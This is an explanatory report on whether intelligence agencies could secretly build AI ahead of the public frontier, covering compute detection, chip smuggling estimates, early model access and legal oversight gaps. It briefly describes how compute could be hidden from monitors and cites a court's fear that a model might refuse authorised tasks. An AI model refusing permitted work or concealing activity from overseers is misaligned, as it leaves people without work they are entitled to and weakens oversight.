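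Power draw could in principle also reveal whether a site is training a model or running one. During training, thousands of chips calculate for a moment, then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether software could detect this rhythm, using mainly synthetic data that assumed power falls by about 30% in each pause. On one real chip the swing was only about 0.4%, though the effect should be much stronger when many chips pause together. An operator could also flatten the load with batteries, though this requires extra equipment and wastes some energy. The measurement also requires a fast meter on the site's power supply, which a foreign government is unlikely to get at a secret facility.

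### Counting chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate how many exist and ask where they went. Epoch AI builds its world total from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports on Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For most individual estimates, the 90% range spans about a factor of two.

By the end of 2025 the total had reached about 20.2 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million to specific companies. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect most of the 3.4 million to have identifiable owners too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An American agency that bought 100,000 H100e through a contractor would go unnoticed within that remainder.

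China is a special case because US export controls were meant to keep the best chips out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents into the country through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Most of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025.

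The study models smuggling twice, once where chips leave legitimate sales channels and once where they go on sale in China. Both models repeatedly draw random values for each unknown quantity and record the spread of results.

The first model starts from a list of alleged cases. American indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres, a gap of about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts the cases for weak evidence, then scales up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and reporters detected about 25% of the total,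 and possibly anywhere from 10% to 80%. The full model's median is 530,000 H100e, and a rough version of the calculation gives a similar answer. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro case and half of Megaspeed's, then taking a fifth off the total for inaccurate reporting, leaves about 150,000 H100e. Dividing that by 25% gives about 600,000.

The detection rate affects this model's estimate more than any other input, and it is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). If investigators had caught only 10% of the smuggling, the rough calculation would give 1.5 million.

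The second model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, many handling a few dozen chips a month and some handling thousands. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger volumes from April to July 2025, when the US government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. It also assumed that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and scaled up the total to include the rest. The median estimate was 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

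Epoch AI then blended the two models, giving more weight to the first because it rests on specific cases. It acknowledges that averaging the draws narrows the range and raises the median. The narrower range is justified only if the two models' errors are independent, so a cautious reader might prefer the range of 180,000 to 2.3 million that the models cover separately. Earlier estimates are similar but not independent of this one. The analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total at 452,000 H100e by building on a 2024 study from the Center for a New American Security, parts of which Epoch AI also used for its dealer model. Epoch AI's claim that the true figure is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 is slightly at odds with its own model, which gives at least a 5% chance that it does not.

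Customs data provides separate support for a large figure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggled chips could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but customs records often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as differences in how offices classify goods or record where a shipment came from.

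C4ADS identified 50 shipments that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, and the Supermicro case alone is nearly 190 times as large. C4ADS also traced the owners of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found people who may have ties to China. The shipment records are much firmer evidence than a statistical model because each one lists a cargo and a route, but they cover too little of the trade for anyone to estimate its size from them. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

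The estimate covers chips that may be in China without an official record of their arrival, not the size of a secret programme. Most smuggled chips probably went to companies and universities that wanted them for ordinary work, and buying them is legal inside China. A secret programme could use some of the unrecorded chips, and it could also use Huawei chips that never pass through customs.

### Leaks, defectors and whistleblowers

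Someone who has worked inside a programme can provide details that the other methods cannot, such as the number of racks in a hall, the size of the team and what the models are for. Larger programmes have more people who could talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claims about AI, including those about chip production.

Turning testimony into an estimate is difficult because most insiders see only part of the work. Snowden was an exception because he administered computer systems and could copy documents from far outside his own job. An engineer in one compartment might know of 2,000 chips in one hall but not whether there are ten more halls like it, which leads to an underestimate. Defectors can also exaggerate, because a dramatic story may bring them money or asylum. Governments can believe what they want to hear,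 as the United States did with an Iraqi defector's account of mobile weapons laboratories before the 2003 war.

Leaks also go out of date quickly. World AI capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so if a secret programme only kept pace, a two-year-old document would understate its current size by a factor of about 11. A lack of leaks is also weak evidence against the existence of a small programme. A few dozen people with clearances can keep a secret for years, especially when US law steers intelligence employees with complaints towards inspectors and congressional committees that also keep secrets.

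### From dollars to chips to megawatts

Suppose an American agency has $3 billion to spend on AI hardware and the buildings for it. That would be just under 4% of the National Intelligence Program's budget, in line with the increase of several billion dollars for computing that the NSA has reportedly sought.

**Chips.** The price per H100e depends on whether it includes buildings and power equipment. In the Supermicro case, the servers alone cost about $18,000 per H100e. New Carlisle cost $35 billion for 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each, including buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI (2025) puts the typical cost of a complete AI data centre at $29 billion per gigawatt, or about $32,000 per H100e at OpenAI's ratio of power to chips. At an assumed price of $30,000, the agency gets 100,000 H100e. It may get more, since the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

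At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, 100,000 H100e would need about 110 MW. That is more than the Utah data centre's electrical capacity when it opened, so the agency would need new buildings or most of two existing sites.

**Share of world compute.** World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li. At that rate, the 20 million H100e of late 2025 would grow to around 50 million by December 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that quarterly sales of new computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Companies sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, so they would have sold about 33 million more in 2026, which gives about the same total. The agency's 100,000 H100e would be 0.2% of that total.

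| Assumption changed | H100e | Power | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 110 MW | 0.2% |
| Budget doubles to $6 billion | 200,000 | 220 MW | 0.4% |
| Price doubles to $60,000 per H100e | 50,000 | 55 MW | 0.1% |
| Power per H100e doubles | 100,000 | 220 MW | 0.2% |
| World compute doubles to 100 million H100e | 100,000 | 110 MW | 0.1% |

The errors can compound. If the budget and the price could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the agency might have anywhere from 25,000 to 400,000 H100e. If power per chip could be wrong by the same factor as well, the site could draw anywhere from 14 MW, barely above the size that satellites reliably find, to 880 MW, which would make it one of the largest data centres in the world. The budget is the least certain input because outsiders have no evidence for it beyond the total. The published figures do not rule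 out the very unlikely case that the whole $19 billion increase in the military intelligence request went on AI hardware, which would buy more than 600,000 H100e.

Even 400,000 H100 equivalents would be less than a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. An agency would have to misdirect a lot of money, or have far more of it than outsiders think, for its own chips to rival a leading developer's.

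### Rented chips and better algorithms

The agency could rent chips instead of buying them. At $15,000 per H100e per year, the same $3 billion would rent 200,000 H100e for a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies. If the agency did the same, chip accounts would list the chips as Amazon's or Microsoft's, and satellite images would show one more hall on a campus the company had already announced. The only external sign might be a classified contract, or a cloud company with less capacity to sell than its buildings suggest.

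The smuggling estimate, too, leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers use over the internet. US rules generally allow this remote use. A Chinese security service could rent computing power in Malaysia through a front company without smuggling anything.

No method based on hardware can measure the quality of the algorithms a programme uses to train and run its models. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about three times a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Most of these improvements spread to all developers through published papers and staff who change jobs. But if an agency had kept a year's worth of progress to itself, its 100,000 H100e would be equivalent to 300,000 running public algorithms, with no change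 in its budget, cooling towers or power bill.

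## Could an agency have AI that is ahead of the public frontier?

People who suspect that intelligence agencies have better AI than the public often point to cryptography, the science of codes. Twice in the 1970s, people working for or with an agency made a major discovery, kept it secret, and stayed years ahead of academics.

### Two secrets from the 1970s

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key first. Distributing these keys was a problem for the armed forces in the 1960s, according to *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* by James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ. Like everyone else, Ellis assumed that a shared key was necessary, until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone, an American company. The report proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise,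 although the two callers had never shared a secret.

One night, Ellis wondered whether coded messages could work in a similar way, and within minutes he had proved that they could in principle. He set out the proof in an internal report in January 1970. He left colleagues who knew more number theory to find a practical method, and Clifford Cocks did so in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the result, N, to the sender. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. If the primes were 3 and 11, N would be 33 and the message "2" would become 8. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily reverse the calculation. An eavesdropper who knows only N has to find the primes first, which takes impossibly long if they are large enough.

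Academics caught up within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976. In April 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published RSA, which is almost the same as Cocks's method. GCHQ had a lead of about six years on the idea and a little over three on the method. It said nothing in public until December 1997, when it released Ellis's account a few days after his death (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* also credits the British team.

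The other case began around 1974, when a small team at IBM designed the cipher that became the US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers, at the time. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. DES mixes the secret key into both messages identically, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The cipher then passes the messages through lookup tables, which make some differences more likely than others. In one table, a particular input difference can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of the eight occurs a quarter of the time. An attacker can work out parts of the key by following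 the most likely differences through all 16 rounds of the cipher.

IBM chose the tables in the Data Encryption Standard to make differential cryptanalysis as hard as possible. Even the best version of the attack needed the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. After discussions with the NSA, the designers kept their reasons secret, because the technique worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if they had published it. Some outsiders suspected a hidden weakness in the tables, but IBM was concealing how they strengthened the cipher. Academics began publishing the technique in 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew of it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, who are best known for the discovery, notes that the IBM team had to stay silent for 18 years.

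These leads took few resources to gain and keep. Three people did the main work at GCHQ, and Coppersmith lists ten developers at IBM. Ellis needed no equipment for his proof. Few academics studied codes in the early 1970s, so the agencies and their contractors employed most of the experts. Ellis explained that cryptographers also had a reason to keep quiet, unlike most scientists, who gain by publishing first, because their work is worth most when adversaries know least about it.

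The two cases show that an agency can be years ahead without outsiders noticing, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Ellis wrote that agencies normally reveal such secrets only when secrecy has no further benefit, so there may be other cases that outsiders have not heard of. Outsiders are also unlikely to hear about the many times an agency looked for something and academics found it first. GCHQ did not anticipate a family of public-key schemes based on the "knapsack problem", although these turned out to be weak.

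### Why AI is harder to lead in secret

Researchers usually have to test a new way of training a model to find out whether it works, and results on a small model do not always carry over to a large one. An agency that spent $3 billion on hardware would have only a small fraction of OpenAI's computing power. It would also need people who have trained frontier models, most of whom work for a handful of companies.

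Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the US government is in no position to compete with AI companies. He and Horowitz each assess a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in the national security agencies in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen describes the United States as a major customer for technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Companies built the data centres and the models, so the government tries to control the technology through contracts. It wants several rival suppliers, and a guarantee that no company can disable or substantially change a system in use without government approval. It also plans to build a test range and hire its own evaluators to check the models it buys.

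A government with an equally good model of its own would have less need for such terms. Nguyen was also well placed to know about the NSA's AI work, although former officials cannot reveal classified programmes and may never have heard of some of them. Nguyen allows for exceptions, writing that the national security community has lost control of the core technology "even where it remains ahead", but does not say where that is.

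### What a state could build if it chose to

Enough money could overcome the shortage of chips. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) asked what the United States could build if it pooled private AI resources and spent as large a share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

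The study measures a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Berg and Ho first divided three years of spending at the Apollo level by the price of computing, which gave 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP for a 100-day run with the chips working at 40% of their peak speed. They then extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 and a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lies between the two estimates and is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

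Such a project would put the largest training run about two years ahead of the trend, and pooling the companies' existing chips would by itself gain about one year. This is probably the best available estimate of how far ahead a determined government could get by spending alone. But the study assumes ample political support, and it acknowledges that very large runs need a series of smaller trial runs first, which take time. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might both prompt the project and cut off its chip supply.

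Berg and Ho left open how secret the project would be, but secrecy is hard to imagine given their numbers. The project would cost between one and a half and three times the whole National Intelligence Program, and the companies' customers would lose much of the computing they use. A single site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. This is probably an underestimate, because it works out at about 27 MW per 100,000 H100e, while OpenAI had about 110 MW for the same amount of computing at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio the project would need 30 gigawatts, or perhaps 15 if newer chips halved the power required. Spreading the work over existing data centres would avoid needing one enormous site, but customers would still notice the missing capacity.

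China would find it harder still. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the whole country had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A secret Chinese project would have needed most of them just to match OpenAI.

### Ways to be partly ahead

An agency can be ahead of the public in some respects without training a frontier model. The easiest way is to get a company's model early, as the NSA seems to have done with Mythos Preview. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compares it with public models from April 2026. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 57.7% for the best public model in the comparison. It scored 94.5% on a set of very difficult science questions, barely above the 94.3% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the NSA had a large lead over the public in some tasks and almost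 none in others. About 40 organisations shared that lead, which lasted only a few months, until Anthropic released Fable 5.

The June 2026 order on covered frontier models could make early access routine, at least to models from companies that volunteer. Outsiders do not know whether the NSA may use those models for intelligence work before their release or may only test them.

Agencies can also use models in ways the public cannot. The NSA's version of Mythos 5, for example, was less restricted. The government wants fewer limits on how it uses models. Nguyen recounts that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Under the June memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use.

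An agency can also gain an advantage by spending more on a model that everyone has. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that models can do many tasks only when they have enough computing power to reason at length. An agency that spends thousands of dollars on one problem might discover abilities that ordinary customers never see. Any rich company might do the same, so this is a weak lead.

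Training on classified data, which companies cannot buy, could give an agency's model abilities that public models lack. A model trained on decades of intercepted calls would probably beat any public model at understanding a rare dialect or the slang of a foreign army. This is an inference from the data the agencies hold. Claude Gov's improved command of languages shows that agencies want such abilities, but not that anyone trained the model on secret intercepts. The advantage would be narrow, since intercepts are unlikely to make a model much better at mathematics or programming.

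A secret discovery about algorithms would be the closest equivalent to what Ellis and Cocks did. A small team could find a more efficient way to train models, test it on a few thousand chips and tell nobody. But far more people work on AI today than worked on codes in 1970, and the companies have far more chips to test their ideas on. They also keep discoveries to themselves, so an agency competes with hidden research as well as published papers. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic, which credited human research for the jump in ability that came with Mythos but said this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". An agency with early access to the model would benefit from that research without necessarily learning how it worked.

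### The models that companies keep to themselves

The best-documented AI ahead of the public frontier belongs to the companies that build it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to long extracts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers saw training records and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

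The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had at least three recent unreleased models, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and the last of the three in September or October, so it had held Model 2 without releasing it for at least three months when METR published.

The unreleased models also changed METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic had reported that its benchmark scores were rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR put the increase at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as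 3. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

If the estimate is right, early access is worth more than it used to be, because a three-month lead over the public now represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did in 2024. However, there is no public sign that the NSA or any other agency had access to Models 2, 3 or 4.

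Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". IBM and the NSA hid differential cryptanalysis for much the same reason, though Anthropic was partly protecting its own advantage.

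METR could reveal this much only because Anthropic gave it access. Outsiders also learn about unreleased models through accidents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that a badly configured website had exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents in March 2026, including draft announcements of Mythos. Anthropic has since given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that they may publish assessments without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. No intelligence agency has publicly offered independent researchers anything similar.

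Agencies may not always lack the staff to compete. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, although people still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants. If models came to do most of the research themselves, an agency with a copy of a good model would need far fewer scarce experts, though it would still need the chips.

### What would change the answer

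The evidence suggests that agencies currently get access to some models a few months early and have permission to use them in ways the public cannot. Both advantages depend on companies. An agency probably also has specialised models that outperform public ones on its own secret data. It is very unlikely that any agency has trained a general-purpose model better than the companies' own unreleased models.

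A change in what agencies try to buy would be one reason to reconsider. If the NSA lost access to the best commercial models and didn't try to regain it or find a replacement, while its computing budget kept growing, it might have something better. So far it has done the opposite. A leaked document or satellite images showing several hundred thousand AI chips at government sites would be stronger evidence, especially if experienced researchers were also leaving AI companies for jobs they could not discuss.

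Investigators might also catch a state's hackers doing things that the best commercial models could not do in tests. That would be harder to interpret, since the hackers might be very skilled or have stolen an unreleased model from a company. A secret algorithm would be even harder to detect, and outsiders would probably learn of it only after someone at a company or university had discovered the same thing.

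## Do AI laws apply to intelligence agencies?

AI laws mostly do not apply to intelligence agencies. The main AI laws and treaties exclude national security, so an agency that trained or adapted a model in secret would break few rules written for AI. Constitutions, human rights treaties and surveillance statutes still bind it, but most of those predate machines that can read everything an agency collects.

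### Where the European and UN rules stop

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the broadest sets of AI rules in the world. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The same paragraph protects member states' powers over national security, which the EU's founding treaty already reserves to them.

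The word "exclusively" is hard to apply because intelligence agencies and police can use the same software. Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the Act, covers such cases. If a company sells a face-matching program to both an intelligence service and the police, the company must meet the Act's requirements because of the police sales, but the intelligence service can still use the program for national security without following the Act. If the service later lends border guards a tool built only for spying, the Act applies to the guards' use. The Act does not apply when an agency adopts a civilian product for national security.

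These distinctions are hard to apply to a service that does both jobs. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also investigates crimes with police powers, and an outsider could rarely tell whether a particular search was for intelligence or policing. The Act does not define national security. Civil-liberties groups such as European Digital Rights campaigned against the exclusion, fearing that governments would invoke national security to exempt surveillance of protesters or migrants. Governments replied that the EU had no power over national security.

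The EU's highest court held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security when it orders telecoms companies to keep their customers' data. By that reasoning, EU law covers companies that states compel to help intelligence agencies, but much less of what the agencies do with their own equipment.

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it and, if the model is among the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks. These duties still apply if the company sells a copy to an agency. But they begin when a company puts a model on the market, so they probably would not apply to a model that an agency trained for itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay and simplify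 the rules on high-risk systems. The proposal would leave the national security exclusion unchanged.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. It lets governments decide whether to apply it to intelligence work and other activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Canada and Japan signed in 2025 on the same terms.

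In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military matters. That limit does not clearly exclude civilian agencies such as the CIA or China's Ministry of State Security. The ambiguity matters little in practice, because the panel summarises existing research, the dialogue is a forum for governments, and neither can demand information from a state. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 without widening its mandate.

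### What the American memorandum changes

In the United States, the rules for AI in intelligence agencies come mainly from the president. In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a framework for applying it. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that campaigns for privacy. One prohibited use was tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights.

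President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds both the Biden memorandum and the guidance issued under it, so the detailed prohibitions lapsed at once, while officials had 90 days to write new rules. In the meantime, a much shorter list in NSPM-11 itself forbade agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", though the surveillance ban mostly restates existing law.

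The new rules are to come in two documents. One is a governance policy for AI in national security systems, including requirements for agencies to report on their use of AI. The White House's budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems must write this policy in consultation with the heads of the relevant intelligence agencies, so major users of AI will have a say in the rules for using it. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The other document is a classified annex on sensitive issues.

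NSPM-11 also permits an agency to build a frontier model in secret. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, but lets them develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It sets no limit on the size of such a model and does not require agencies to tell the public about it. It gave officials 90 days to plan how agencies would get enough computing power, including new high-security AI computing facilities if Congress funds them. A secret frontier programme would need some of this infrastructure, but the memorandum is not evidence that anyone has started one.

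NSPM-11 also bans vendors from disabling or secretly altering systems that agencies depend on, and orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

The text of NSPM-11 and a fact sheet are public. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether officials have finished the governance policy, the annex or the computing plan. NSPM-11 does not order them to publish any of the three, and the annex would stay secret anyway, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials met the deadline. The memorandum creates no legal rights against the government, so no one could go to court to enforce it.

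### When a contract does the work of a law

The clause on vendors followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who decides what the military may do with a model. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

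The difference matters because the law permits a lot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records covering millions of people. Human analysts could examine only a few of those people's records, but a model could build a profile of everyone in the data. Amodei also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

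The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic had offered to let officials call and ask for exceptions, which the Pentagon took as a demand for the right to approve operations. Amodei replied that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch vendors.

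On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. The Pentagon was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

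Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. One of the statutes concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not impose a blacklist of this kind.

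The Pentagon won the other case. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. They held that the company's motives did not matter under this statute. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

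The two rulings are compatible. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court was concerned with restrictions that Anthropic might build in before installation. Its ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

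Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

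Anthropic's terms limited the Pentagon's use of Claude, as a statute might have, but they were a poor substitute for one. Lin described them as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone had told it. An American under surveillance could not have relied on the contract, and the Pentagon could avoid the limits by buying from a company with looser terms.

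The designation may also discourage other developers from setting limits. Seventeen former senior security officials, including Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, made this argument to the appeals court. They wrote that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might bring a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their brief.

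### Oversight inside the secrecy

Some people outside the agencies, and some independent officials within them, can see classified work. Their powers come from laws on intelligence in general, so they can ask about AI even where no AI law applies.

The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees also shape the agencies' budgets, which gives them leverage. But they depend on the agencies for most of what they know, and members cannot freely repeat it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not. Wyden knew about the NSA's secret collection of phone records but could not correct Clapper without revealing it. The public learned about the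 programme three months later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

A committee can also question an agency's suppliers. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information and to work with the White House on those requests, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. That could make AI companies a less useful source for Congress, especially if they fear losing contracts.

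**Inspectors general** are watchdogs inside the agencies, with access to classified files and staff. One could check whether an agency had tested a model before using it, or whether analysts had run unlawful searches. The CIA's director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees. A president can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

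**Courts** oversee some surveillance. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves certain kinds of collection and reviews the rules for searching and keeping the results. It sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. It has no general authority over the AI that agencies use, and much of their spying abroad never comes before it.

People who want to challenge surveillance in an ordinary court must first show that it affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a case because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Anthropic could sue because the president announced its punishment on social media, but someone whom a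 secret model had wrongly flagged as a threat might never find out, and so might never be able to sue.

**The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** can examine classified counterterrorism programmes and publish what it finds. In a 2014 report, it concluded that the NSA's phone records programme lacked a sound legal basis and had made no concrete difference to any terrorism investigation. The board has little say over intelligence work unrelated to terrorism, and it can only give advice. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving one, too few to take formal decisions.

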